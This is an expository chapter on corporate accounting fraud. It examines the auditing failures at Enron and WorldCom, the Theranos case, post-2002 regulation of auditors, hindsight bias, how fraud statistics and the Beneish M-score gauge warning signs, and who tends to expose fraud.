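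Andersen kept Enron as a client despite classing it as a maximum risk, and the scandal destroyed the firm. In theory, concern for their reputation keeps auditors honest. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990) that no client's fees could make up for what a large firm would lose if people thought it covered up fraud. Enron's $52 million in fees was about 1/170 of Andersen's worldwide annual revenue of about $9 billion. If a scandal would cost a year's revenue, keeping Enron made sense only if the chance of one was below 1 in 170 a year.

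Applying the theory to individual partners could explain Duncan's conduct, but not why thirteen other partners agreed to keep Enron as a client. Duncan's career depended on Enron far more than Andersen did, so he might rationally have taken a risk that was foolish for the firm. Most of the other partners had less to gain from Enron than he did. They may have thought that accounting they considered defensible could not ruin them.

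Some evidence suggests that investors value an auditor's reputation. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell in the days after it admitted destroying Enron documents. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) attributed much of the fall to other news at the time. Even if the first study is right, a punishment that comes after a fraud is public will deter only auditors who expect it to be exposed.

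Consulting income is a poor explanation by itself. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that had corrected their accounts with similar ones that had not. They found no consistent link between corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors for internal audit or financial systems work. Corrections were somewhat more common where companies had paid for other, unspecified services, and less common where they had paid more for tax work. Counting corrections may miss some of the damage, though, because an auditor who gives in to managers also makes a correction less likely.

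Commercial pressure would have worked differently at WorldCom, because an auditor that has not found a fraud cannot be taking money to hide it. But a firm that wants to please its client and keep its own costs down may do fewer tests or accept the client's refusal of a request. This fits Coffee's account if gatekeepers can fail through lack of effort as well as through complicity.

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey, 2004) examined corrections to the accounts of about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After allowing for the clients' size, region and industry, it found no evidence that Andersen's record differed from those of the other large audit firms. This weakens the common view that Andersen's culture was to blame for the whole episode.

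This supports Coffee, who blamed conditions that affected every firm. It also counts against the reputation theory, because clients who wanted a more careful auditor would have had trouble finding one among the large firms. But the study treated small corrections much like huge ones, and its data ended before WorldCom's correction in 2002, so Andersen's failures could have been average in number and still the worst in severity.

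### Andersen's conviction and its reversal

Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice, so the jury was not asked to decide whether its audits were honest. In October 2001, as the SEC began asking about Enron, an Andersen lawyer reminded the Houston office of the firm's policy on discarding documents, and Duncan told his team to follow it. Staff then shredded papers and deleted emails until the SEC sent a subpoena in November.

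Duncan pleaded guilty and testified against Andersen. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. Clients had begun to leave months before the conviction, which completed a collapse that was already under way. Andersen had employed about 28,000 people in the United States.

In May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade others to destroy documents. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed" it was acting lawfully, and had not required them to connect the shredding to any particular official proceeding. The justices held that the instructions were wrong on both points. Prosecutors did not retry the case, and Duncan withdrew his guilty plea.

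Neither Andersen's conviction nor its reversal shows whether the firm audited Enron well, because neither court was judging the audits. Neuhausen's email and the record of the February 2001 meeting are much better evidence of the quality of those audits.

### What the law changed for auditors

The auditing profession largely supervised itself until 2002. The House Committee on Financial Services held a hearing, *Wrong Numbers* (2002), two weeks after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. John LaFalce, the committee's senior Democrat, called for a tough public regulator of auditors. Richard Baker, a Republican subcommittee chairman, thought the SEC could do the job without a new agency. Congress sided with LaFalce later that month in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work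 and can punish them.

The ban on auditors selling internal audit and most consulting services would have cost Andersen much of its non-audit income from Enron. Auditors may still do tax work for a client if the audit committee approves it. The lead partner must also leave a client's audit after five years, to keep partners from building a career on one client as Duncan did.

Auditors must now tell the audit committee which alternative accounting treatments they have discussed with managers, and which one the firm prefers. This requirement might not have brought Bass's objections to Enron's directors, because Duncan's team had overruled him, so the firm's official preference was Duncan's. Since 2019, auditors of large companies have also had to describe publicly the matters that required their hardest judgments. Under that rule, Enron's shareholders would probably have read something like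 the risk ratings that Andersen showed only to the directors.

The change most relevant to WorldCom was an auditing standard from the accounting profession in October 2002, which requires auditors to test journal entries for signs that managers have bypassed controls. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it illegal for executives to mislead an auditor, though this may not deter people who are already committing fraud. The act required auditors of public companies to give an opinion on the companies' controls, but Congress later exempted small companies and many newly listed ones.

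### Whether audits got better

The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from comparing auditors that the PCAOB can inspect with those it cannot. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, even though firms in their countries audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a client might fail, and that their clients manipulated earnings less. Because governments decided which auditors could be inspected, the result is less likely to reflect good auditors volunteering.

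Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the start of audit inspections in the United States. Share prices began to respond more strongly to unexpected earnings, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Their trust does not show that the figures were accurate, since WorldCom's investors had also been confident.

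Managers may also have changed their methods. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the law passed, companies manipulated accounting estimates less but changed the business itself more to reach their targets, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An auditor usually has no grounds to object to such changes, since the resulting accounts are accurate.

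In 2024 the inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But Andersen's opinions on WorldCom would have had the same deficiency, and it was still not rare more than twenty years later.

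Audit firms have also tried to cheat the inspectors. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, and reviewed its work on them beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. WorldCom's managers had similarly used advance knowledge of Andersen's plan for auditing capital spending.

### The regulator in 2026

An attempt to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025. The House of Representatives voted that May to transfer the board's work to the SEC, roughly as Baker had wanted in 2002, but Congress dropped the measure after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. Supporters said the transfer would remove duplication and cost, while opponents feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors and the access the board had negotiated abroad.

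The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, so it could change the board without a new law. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new leadership. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the audit firm Ernst & Young, to replace her and appointed three other new members. The board's 2026 budget was about $362 million, roughly 9 percent less than the year before. The board had also postponed a new standard on audit firms' quality control by a year, to December 2026.

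The PCAOB inspects audits of public companies and brokers. A private company can still raise hundreds of millions of dollars without an audit, as Theranos did, if its investors are willing.

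## Could the warning signs have told fraud from honest risk?

A board without a reliable audit has to judge from warning signs. In *Levin's Opening Statement* (2002), Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate's Enron investigation, described six of the signs his staff had found. He did not say how often honest companies showed the same signs, but he conceded that they commonly used the same kinds of financing as Enron, only more sparingly.

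The number of warning signs found at a company means little unless we know how many kinds the investigators looked for. If they search an honest company's papers for 60 kinds of sign, and each has a 20 percent chance of appearing, they will find about 12.

Fast growth is among the weakest signs. In *What Does Enron Teach Us About NVIDIA?* (2024), Harry Mamaysky, a finance professor at Columbia, looked for periods when other companies' share prices rose much as Enron's did between March 1999 and March 2000. He found a matching year for each of Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta, none of which went bankrupt. He searched many possible starting dates to find these matches, and his point was that anyone who does this will find some.

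The LJM partnerships were a much stronger sign. According to Levin, no director had ever approved or heard of such an arrangement, so the directors could see in 1999 that it was unusual. A sign can be strong even if few frauds show it. If one fraudulent company in 50 let its finance chief run a fund like LJM, and one honest company in 1,000 did, the sign would be 20 times as common among frauds as among honest companies.

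Other signs pointed to risk more than to deception. Levin said the directors knew by April 2001 that 64 percent of Enron's assets were troubled or not performing, which could equally be true of an honest company with bad investments. Andersen's "high" risk ratings are harder to interpret without knowing how many of its other clients received them, which a director could have asked Andersen.

### Judging a decision after the outcome

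People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested its effect on judgments of negligence with 76 Stanford students, who listened to about half an hour of recorded evidence on a city's new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. Hiring the operator was worth the money only if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent a year.

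Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, with instructions to consider only what the city had known when it decided not to hire anyone. At the hearing, 24 percent of the students chose to hire the operator, while 57 percent at the trial said the city should have done so. For half of the trial group, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference.

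The experiment used students who decided alone, and a trial may encourage people to assign blame regardless of how likely they think a flood was. But the students at the trial also estimated a higher chance of a flood, which suggests that a tendency to blame does not fully explain the result.

An outcome can also be evidence about the earlier risk, as *Hindsight Evidence*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, argues about the courts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a flood at 2 percent and another at 20 percent. A flood in the first winter is a good reason to trust the second expert more, but it does not show that the city should have known beforehand whom to trust. Enron's collapse is similarly good evidence that its hedges were dangerous, but much weaker evidence that the directors could have known this when they approved them.

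In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) review the research on hindsight bias and report that judges are less prone to it than jurors, but not immune. They also report that the bias grows with the severity of the outcome, which matters here because few business outcomes are more severe than Enron's.

Blaming hindsight bias can also be an excuse. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 amid allegations of a €3.2 billion fraud. When European regulators criticized the German panel that enforced accounting rules, the panel replied that their findings were "distorted by hindsight bias". But the *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. Warnings given before the outcome was known are the best answer to this excuse, and there were some at Enron too, such as Benjamin Neuhausen's email about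 LJM.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of companies are committing fraud, and that one warning sign appears at 80 percent of the fraudulent companies and 20 percent of the honest ones. A second sign appears at the same rates. Within each group, companies with the first sign are no more or less likely than the others to have the second. The table shows the results for 1,000 companies.

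| Companies | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With the first sign | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| With both signs | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Without the first sign | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The first sign triples the chance of fraud, but more than two-thirds of the companies that show it are honest. Honest companies outnumber fraudulent ones nine to one overall, so even if only a small share of them show the sign, they outnumber the frauds that show it.

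The second sign adds less evidence of fraud if it has the same cause as the first, and none if it always comes with the first. A fast-growing company, for example, may have both new customers who haven't yet paid and a constant need to borrow. If half of the 180 honest companies with the first sign also have the second, then 64 frauds and 90 honest companies have both, and the chance of fraud is 42 percent instead of 64 percent.

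Many of the warning signs the Senate identified at Enron were related in this way. Once the directors had accepted Fastow's conflict of interest for LJM1, an observer could learn little more from their later votes to accept it again. The first Raptor also depended on LJM2. A dozen such signs may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones.

A 31 percent chance of fraud is enough to justify an inquiry, but not to dismiss the chief executive. Suppose an inquiry costs $2 million and has an even chance of uncovering any fraud, and that uncovering it early saves $100 million. The expected saving is about $15 million, far more than the inquiry costs. Suppose also that dismissing a dishonest chief executive saves $100 million, while dismissing an honest one costs the company $100 million. A board that dismisses the chief executive at 31 percent then loses $38 million on average.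 The board can also stop an inquiry that finds nothing, but an honest executive it has publicly dismissed may not come back.

### How much fraud goes undetected

The 10 percent starting figure is close to an estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). To count undetected frauds, the paper used Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that happens to affect one group and not another. About a fifth of large public companies had used Andersen and suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched them for frauds like Enron's.

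The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets of more than $750 million. It counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. In a hypothetical example, investigators expose fraud at 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of the others. If fraud is equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposes all the fraud at the former Andersen clients, then normal scrutiny exposes only a third of frauds.

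The actual ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections to accounts, 0.47 for investors' lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement actions. The best estimate was that normal scrutiny finds 33 percent of frauds, with a likely range of 24 to 45 percent. In an average year around the time of Enron, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing frauds that later led to a substantial legal settlement. Dividing that by 0.33 to include undetected frauds gives a total of about 10 percent of large companies, with a range of 7 to 14 percent.

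The assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups is reasonable. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of more fraud at Andersen's clients. The groups also had similar rates of newly discovered fraud from 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is certainly too strong, which is why the 10 percent figure is presented as a minimum. But the figure may also be too high, because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections to defensible accounts, and companies under suspicion may have settled weak lawsuits. The settlements did not establish that anyone intended to deceive.

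Some of the results also rest on few cases. Auditors exposed only 21 frauds in the sample. Leaving out communications and transport companies, the group that would include WorldCom, raises the ratio for those frauds from 0.29 to 0.59, but the ratio for corrections barely changes. In an earlier draft under the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) estimated that one in seven large companies was committing fraud and that only a quarter of frauds came to light.

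The definition of fraud matters even more than these uncertainties. By the same method, 41 percent of large companies misreported their accounts in ways that went beyond clerical errors, but only about 2.5 percent committed severe misreporting of the kind auditors can detect. If the starting chance of fraud is 2.5 percent, the first sign in the example raises it to only 9 percent. If one company in 1,000 is hiding a fraud big enough to destroy it, the same sign raises the chance of such a fraud to less than half a percent.

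Alexander Dyck, who teaches at the Rotman School, also runs a program for company directors. According to the school, he tells them that the problem is "bigger than you might think". He is probably right about fraud in general, but a director who has found a warning sign should not assume that the company is another Enron.

### The M-score

Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, developed the M-score, which combines several warning signs into a single number. For *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999), he chose measures from companies' published accounts that reflect either distortions caused by manipulation or conditions that encourage it. The investing website Old School Value lists the inputs and their weights.

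| Input | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Rise in unpaid customer bills relative to sales | 0.92 |
| Fall in gross profit margin | 0.528 |
| Rise in the share of assets whose value is less certain | 0.404 |
| Sales growth | 0.892 |
| Slower write-down of equipment | 0.115 |
| Rise in overhead relative to sales | –0.172 |
| Rise in debt relative to assets | –0.327 |
| Profit not yet received in cash, relative to assets | 4.679 |

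The first seven inputs compare this year with last year and equal 1 if nothing has changed. To get the score, an analyst multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and subtracts 4.84. A score above –1.78 suggests manipulation. In Beneish's tests on companies he had not used to build the model, this threshold caught 76 percent of manipulators and wrongly flagged 17.5 percent of other companies. Those rates are close to the 80 and 20 percent in the example, so if 10 percent of companies are manipulators, about a third of the flagged companies are too.

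Sales growth is not itself a distortion. According to the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the model includes it because managers of a fast-growing company have a strong motive to hide a slowdown, which would hurt the share price. A company where nothing changes and all profit arrives in cash scores –2.48. If its sales rise by about 79 percent and nothing else changes, it crosses the threshold. Enron's revenue grew by 150 percent in 2000, which on its own would have raised that score to about –1.14, so an honest company growing at the same rate would also have been flagged.

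Some analysts use a lower threshold of about –2.2, which flags far more companies. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* reports that 33 percent of 25,468 Greek companies exceeded it in 2011–2012. Dyck and colleagues found that about six in ten large American companies exceeded it in 1998–2000. Their figure may be too high, because the formula printed in their appendix adds the overhead term instead of subtracting it. But if the figure is right, exceeding the threshold can raise the chance that a company is fraudulent from 10 percent to no more than 17 percent, even if every fraudulent company exceeds it.

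In 1998, students at Cornell University used the M-score to identify Enron as a likely manipulator while Wall Street analysts were still recommending the shares, according to *Beneish M-score* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This shows that Enron's published accounts contained useful evidence three years before the collapse. But one success cannot show how much to trust the M-score when it flags a company, because the same method would have flagged many honest companies that nobody now remembers.

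Beneish has said his model also flagged Enron when he was a consultant to Andersen, according to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University. He said accounting firms' lawyers did not want the firms to use such models because the lawyers feared lawsuits over honest companies wrongly flagged. Andersen already rated Enron a maximum risk and kept it as a client, so another warning might not have changed much.

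The M-score would probably have been less useful at WorldCom, where false entries recorded costs as equipment and so kept the ratio of costs to sales steady. The entries also had little effect on the most heavily weighted part of the score, which uses short-term assets and debts to calculate profit not yet received in cash. At Theranos, outsiders had no published accounts to score.

### Newer fraud detectors

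Researchers have since tried to improve on the M-score, increasingly with machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases instead of following a formula that a person chose. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for each fraud they caught. Beneish was judging rivals to his own model, but the arithmetic behind the result is easy to check.

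In an example from the Kelley School of Business, 60 of 10,000 public companies are fraudulent. The newer models catch 42 of the frauds, nearly twice as many as the M-score, but also flag 3,976 honest companies. This implies that the M-score catches well under half of the frauds, a far smaller share than in Beneish's original tests.

There are so many false alarms mainly because the example starts with a fraud rate of 0.6 percent instead of 10 percent. Some of the supposedly honest companies may also be undetected frauds. But if the 60 known frauds were only a third of the total, there would be 120 more, so at least 3,856 of these alarms would still be false.

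Machine learning models are also limited because they learn from detected frauds, and the ones that escaped may have looked different. Researchers often report how reliably a model ranks a fraudulent company above an honest one. That measure does not depend on how rare fraud is, so a model can score well and still produce mostly false alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on what people do about them. Auditors have to investigate every flagged client carefully, and Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven models were too expensive for auditors to use. Investors can simply avoid the shares, and the M-score was the most economical of the seven models for them. *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, by contrast, argues that accounting researchers try so hard to avoid false alarms that they miss too many manipulators. Missing a manipulator usually costs auditors and investors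 much more than a false alarm does.

### Choosing which signs to follow

Directors are better placed than auditors with thousands of clients to screen, because they oversee only a few companies and can start with a simple check. At Enron, they could have asked for LJM2's offering memorandum without accusing anyone. Suppose such a check exposes three-quarters of frauds and clears nine-tenths of honest companies. Of the 260 companies with the first sign in the example, 60 frauds and 18 honest companies would remain under suspicion, and a full investigation would be easy to justify.

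Checking a warning sign helps only if the check is independent of the sign. Asking Sullivan to explain a figure he had prepared would have added little. An overseer with limited time should prioritize signs that are rare among honest companies and that someone outside management can check, even if other signs look more alarming.

Fear of being judged in hindsight can distort these choices. In Bigus and Georgiou's mathematical model, auditors who expect a mildly biased judge check more than is worthwhile, and investors pay for it through higher fees. If the bias is strong enough, auditors stop trying to satisfy the judge and return to the worthwhile amount of checking. Directors who expect blame for every sign they did not pursue might likewise investigate everything, or they might prefer not to hear about problems at all. The judge in the Boeing case similarly worried about penalizing thorough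 reporting. Directors can partly protect themselves by recording at the time why they pursued one sign and not another.

Boards should also check a few things at random. In the example, 20 of the 100 frauds never show the first sign, and managers who know which signs the board watches can try to hide them.

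## How the three frauds were exposed

No director uncovered any of the three frauds by following up a warning sign. WorldCom's internal auditors found the false accounting entries and took them to the board. At Enron, an investor and a few reporters raised doubts publicly, while an insider's letter to the chairman had very little effect. Two young laboratory workers at Theranos failed to convince the company or a member of its board, so they went to regulators and a newspaper.

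### WorldCom: a question about capital spending

WorldCom's internal auditors came close to finding the fraud six months early. Cynthia Cooper's department audited capital spending in late 2001. According to Beresford and colleagues, it received a chart that December showing "Corporate" had spent $2.3 billion in nine months, about a third of the company's total. The group that ran the whole network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, a manager on Cooper's team, asked what the corporate projects were.

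The investigators never learned what answer he got, but soon afterward a revised chart showed the corporate figure as $204 million. The auditors' final report gave it as $174 million, and a footnote explained that this excluded "line costs", among other things. The footnote was a strong clue to the fraud, but nobody pursued it. The auditors were checking operations, not the accounts, and one employee said they had not wanted to be seen digging in Sullivan's "backyard".

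In late May 2002 Cooper's team began a follow-up audit earlier than planned and widened it to cover some of the accounting. The investigators heard conflicting explanations for the timing. The SEC had sent WorldCom a letter of inquiry in March, and Sullivan had recently screamed at Cooper over a different audit, which may have made her suspicious.

On May 29 Sanjeev Sethi, the manager in capital reporting, told the auditors that "prepaid capacity" explained part of a gap between two spending reports. It came to about $800 million a quarter. The auditors had apparently never heard the term, and Sethi said he did not understand it either. Myers, the controller, then emailed Cooper to ask why she was auditing capital spending when the company was hardly spending anything.

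About a week later, Sullivan told Cooper that "prepaid capacity" meant capitalized line costs. He asked her to delay the audit until the third quarter and cover only the second quarter, saying managers had things to "clean up" in a restructuring. He had indicated that he planned to write off the false assets in a large restructuring charge, so a delayed audit might have found much less.

Cooper's team ignored the request. Gene Morse, one of its managers, gained access to the computerized journal entries and quickly found a false one. On June 17 Cooper and Smith went from office to office asking for documents supporting the entries. Betty Vinson, an accountant who had made one of them, said she did not know what it was for. Her boss, Yates, said he had no idea what prepaid capacity was. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

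Cooper had already told Max Bobbitt, the audit committee's chairman, and Farrell Malone, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit. Both encouraged her to continue. KPMG had become WorldCom's auditor only on May 16, according to the company's statement to the SEC, so Malone had no earlier opinions to defend. On June 20 Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait a few days before telling the committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met that day. WorldCom announced the false entries five days later.

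Cooper had the ledger access that Andersen had requested and never received, and she could reach a director without going through her boss, Sullivan. Even so, she was fortunate that Myers confessed. He told Malone that he would have to create documents to support the entries, and a controller willing to do that could have prolonged the dispute over them.

### Why WorldCom's employees kept quiet

Many employees had known about the entries for a year or more. Those who had worried told investigators they had feared losing their jobs, especially in Mississippi, where WorldCom was one of the largest and best-paying employers. Managers encouraged this fear. When one employee asked Yates about a large discrepancy, he reportedly threatened to throw the employee out of the window if the auditors saw the numbers.

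Others trusted Sullivan, who had won an award from *CFO Magazine* in 1998. Some who saw the capitalized costs assumed he had found a legitimate loophole. He had also given seven managers, including Myers and Yates, $20,000 each of his own money in late 2000. They said he asked for nothing in return, but a gift that large makes it harder to report the person who gave it.

Employees also had no good way to report concerns. Company policy directed them to their manager, human resources or the legal department. The investigators learned of only two complaints to human resources about accounting ethics. The company acted on neither, and both employees soon left. Some people knew that Cooper's internal audit team reported to Sullivan, and one senior manager had never heard of it. Apparently nobody raised an accounting concern with the team before April 2002.

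Anyone who had helped with one quarter's entries had another reason to stay silent, since reporting the next quarter's would have meant confessing. Troy Normand, who worked in general accounting, had taken his concerns to Sullivan, according to a memo by Cooper that CNN (2002) reported. At the end of May 2002 he told colleagues that he was leaving because of the entries. Six of them met, including Normand, Vinson, Yates and Myers, and all seemed to share his discomfort. Myers reportedly said that Sullivan already planned to correct things in the restructuring. None of the six told the internal auditors, who were asking about the same entries that week. People who had helped did risk prison, and a judge later sentenced Vinson to five months.

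### Enron: doubts from public filings

James Chanos ran Kynikos Associates, an investment firm that specialized in short selling. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. In February 2002, Chanos told a U.S. House committee that his interest in Enron began with an article by Jonathan Weil in the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*. Weil had described how energy traders estimated the future profit on long-term contracts and reported it immediately. Chanos had seen managers at other companies abuse this method by making optimistic estimates.

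Chanos then read Enron's annual report for 1999. Even with this generous accounting, Enron was earning only about 7 percent a year before tax on its capital, which he thought probably cost it about 9 percent. On those figures, Enron was losing $2 a year on every $100 of capital. Kynikos began betting against the shares in November 2000. Chanos also knew from other investments that the market for telecommunications capacity was collapsing, while Enron was telling analysts that its new business trading that capacity was worth $20 to $30 a share.

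Enron's directors could have done the same calculation, and they knew more about LJM than Chanos, who read the footnotes on it repeatedly without working out how it affected Enron's finances. But his job gave him a reason to look for bad news, while the directors heard mostly from people who wanted to reassure them.

Chanos also suggested Enron as a story to Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*. Her March 2001 article, "Is Enron Overpriced?", reported that hardly anyone could explain how the company made its money. Before it appeared, Skilling called her unethical, three executives flew to New York to talk to her editors, and Lay complained that she was relying on someone who would profit if the shares fell. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) quotes this account from a *New York Times* report. Lay was right about Chanos's motive, but anyone could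 check the public figures.

At that point, Chanos and McLean had found an expensive company with poor returns and confusing accounts, which also describes some honest companies. They had not found fraud, but their work was a good reason to investigate Enron. A director who read McLean's article could have asked Skilling to answer her question in writing.

### What happened to Watkins's letter

Sherron Watkins had better evidence because she had seen the internal figures on the Raptors. In the summer of 2001 she was working for Fastow, reviewing assets that Enron might sell. The Raptors were supposed to hedge some of them, but the business units' figures showed the losses coming back to Enron. She told the U.S. House of Representatives that colleagues explained this to her "with no concern in their voice". They assumed some accounting rule allowed it, much as WorldCom's employees assumed Sullivan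 had found a loophole.

Watkins did not confront Skilling or Fastow because she thought she would lose her job if she did. She wrote anonymously to Lay on August 14, the day she learned of Skilling's resignation, and met him eight days later for about half an hour. She asked him not to give the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, the law firm that had approved many of the LJM deals, but Enron did.

Enron also told the lawyers not to question Andersen's accounting or analyze the deals in detail, and its general counsel decided not to hire an independent accountant. Watkins spoke to the lawyers for about three hours in September but did not learn of these limits. On October 15 they reported that the main problem was "bad cosmetics". Enron announced the cut in shareholders' equity the next day.

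Fastow found out about the letter by the end of August and wanted to fire Watkins and seize her computer. Cindy Olson, a senior executive, let Watkins copy her files to a new laptop before giving Fastow the old one. Watkins kept a job at Enron. The public did not see her letter until congressional investigators released it in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

Sherron Watkins sent her concerns about Enron in a letter to its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, who let a law firm review them even though it had advised on some of the transactions in question. At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper took her concerns to a director and the company's new external auditor. It is impossible to know whether Enron's audit committee would have handled Watkins's letter better than Lay did, but it could have hired its own accountant to investigate.

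### Theranos: a warning that reached a director

Tyler Shultz, a recent biology graduate, worked at Theranos with Erika Cheung, the laboratory worker whose accuracy checks often failed. According to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, he saw colleagues leave out inconvenient results when they calculated how reliable the Edison was. The company claimed that the device detected 95 percent of syphilis-positive samples, but in one set of experiments it detected 65 percent on the first run and 80 percent on the second.

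Laboratories must regularly test samples from an outside body, using the same methods they use for patients. Theranos tested these samples on commercial machines even when it used the Edison for patients. In early 2014 Shultz wrote to New York State's health department under a false name to ask about this practice, and an official replied that it sounded like cheating. He then emailed Holmes, who passed the message to Balwani. Balwani sent an insulting reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time.

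Tyler Shultz's grandfather George was a Theranos director and had recruited most of the board. Tyler and Erika Cheung told him over dinner what they had seen in the laboratory, but he did not believe them. By Tyler's account, George had heard that hospitals were already using the device in operating rooms and helicopters, which was false.

This dinner is important evidence against John Duncan's belief that one honest employee could have saved Enron by speaking to a director. At Theranos, two employees with direct knowledge spoke to a director, George Shultz, and one of them was his grandson. Shultz could not judge their evidence himself, but he could have asked an outside pathologist to do so, as Bobbitt relied on Malone at WorldCom. Without that advice, he had to choose between believing two people in their early twenties and believing a founder he admired.

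Carreyrou began investigating in February 2015 after a tip from a pathologist and blogger who doubted a flattering magazine profile of Holmes. His first important inside source was Rosendorff, the former laboratory director, and he later spoke to Shultz and Cheung. He also had his own blood tested by Theranos in Arizona and by a conventional laboratory. Theranos marked four results as abnormal that the other laboratory reported as normal. One comparison proves little, but doctors in Arizona gave him similar cases. A director could have made the same comparison by paying for two blood tests.

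Theranos tried to silence Carreyrou's sources. Two of its lawyers surprised Tyler at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign documents. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defense. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit. In September 2015 she wrote to CMS, the laboratory regulator, and its inspectors arrived within days. Theranos could not easily refuse to show them its records, though it could deny what Carreyrou's article reported when it appeared in October.

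### Who usually exposes fraud

The people who exposed the frauds had some reason to doubt what managers told them, and most had someone outside the managers' control to tell. Their access to information varied. Cooper, Watkins, Shultz and Cheung saw raw data, but Chanos had only public filings. Many WorldCom employees had both the data and daily contact with the work but did not speak up.

Dyck and colleagues examined who detects fraud more generally by studying 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first revealed it. In roughly a third of the cases, the company's own management or board did. The table covers the other 152 cases.

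| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---:|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Chanos told Congress that short sellers and financial journalists had exposed almost every major fraud of the previous decade. In this study, these two groups exposed just over a quarter of cases. He was closer to the truth about the biggest frauds, because the journalists' share rises to 24 percent when cases are weighted by the resulting fines and settlements.

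Deciding who exposed a fraud first requires judgment. For Enron, the study credits the Texas edition of the *Journal* rather than Watkins. But Weil's article in that edition appeared about a year before the collapse, and the *Journal*'s later reporting on Fastow's profits led the directors to telephone him. The study may also undercount employees who exposed fraud, since some tip off reporters secretly.

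Dyck and colleagues also estimated that the prospect of a financial reward made someone 23 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, compared with 15 points for inside information and 11.5 for career benefits. Inside information made no clear difference in the largest cases, which fits Chanos's success with public filings.

Most people gained little from speaking up. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client, compared with about 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Journalists did better. Eighteen percent won a promotion within a year, compared with 10 percent of similar colleagues, although the sample included only 17 journalists.

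*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries that its members investigated. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, almost three times as many as the next most common method, and employees supplied 55 percent of the tips. External auditors found 3 percent or less. But most of these cases involved someone stealing from an employer, with a median loss of $104,000. Only 6 percent involved false financial statements, so the survey is a weak guide to frauds run by a chief executive.

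### Hotlines, protection and rewards

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the audit committees of public companies to set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to report accounting concerns. At WorldCom, this would have let employees bypass both Sullivan and human resources. The Act also banned retaliation against employees who report fraud.

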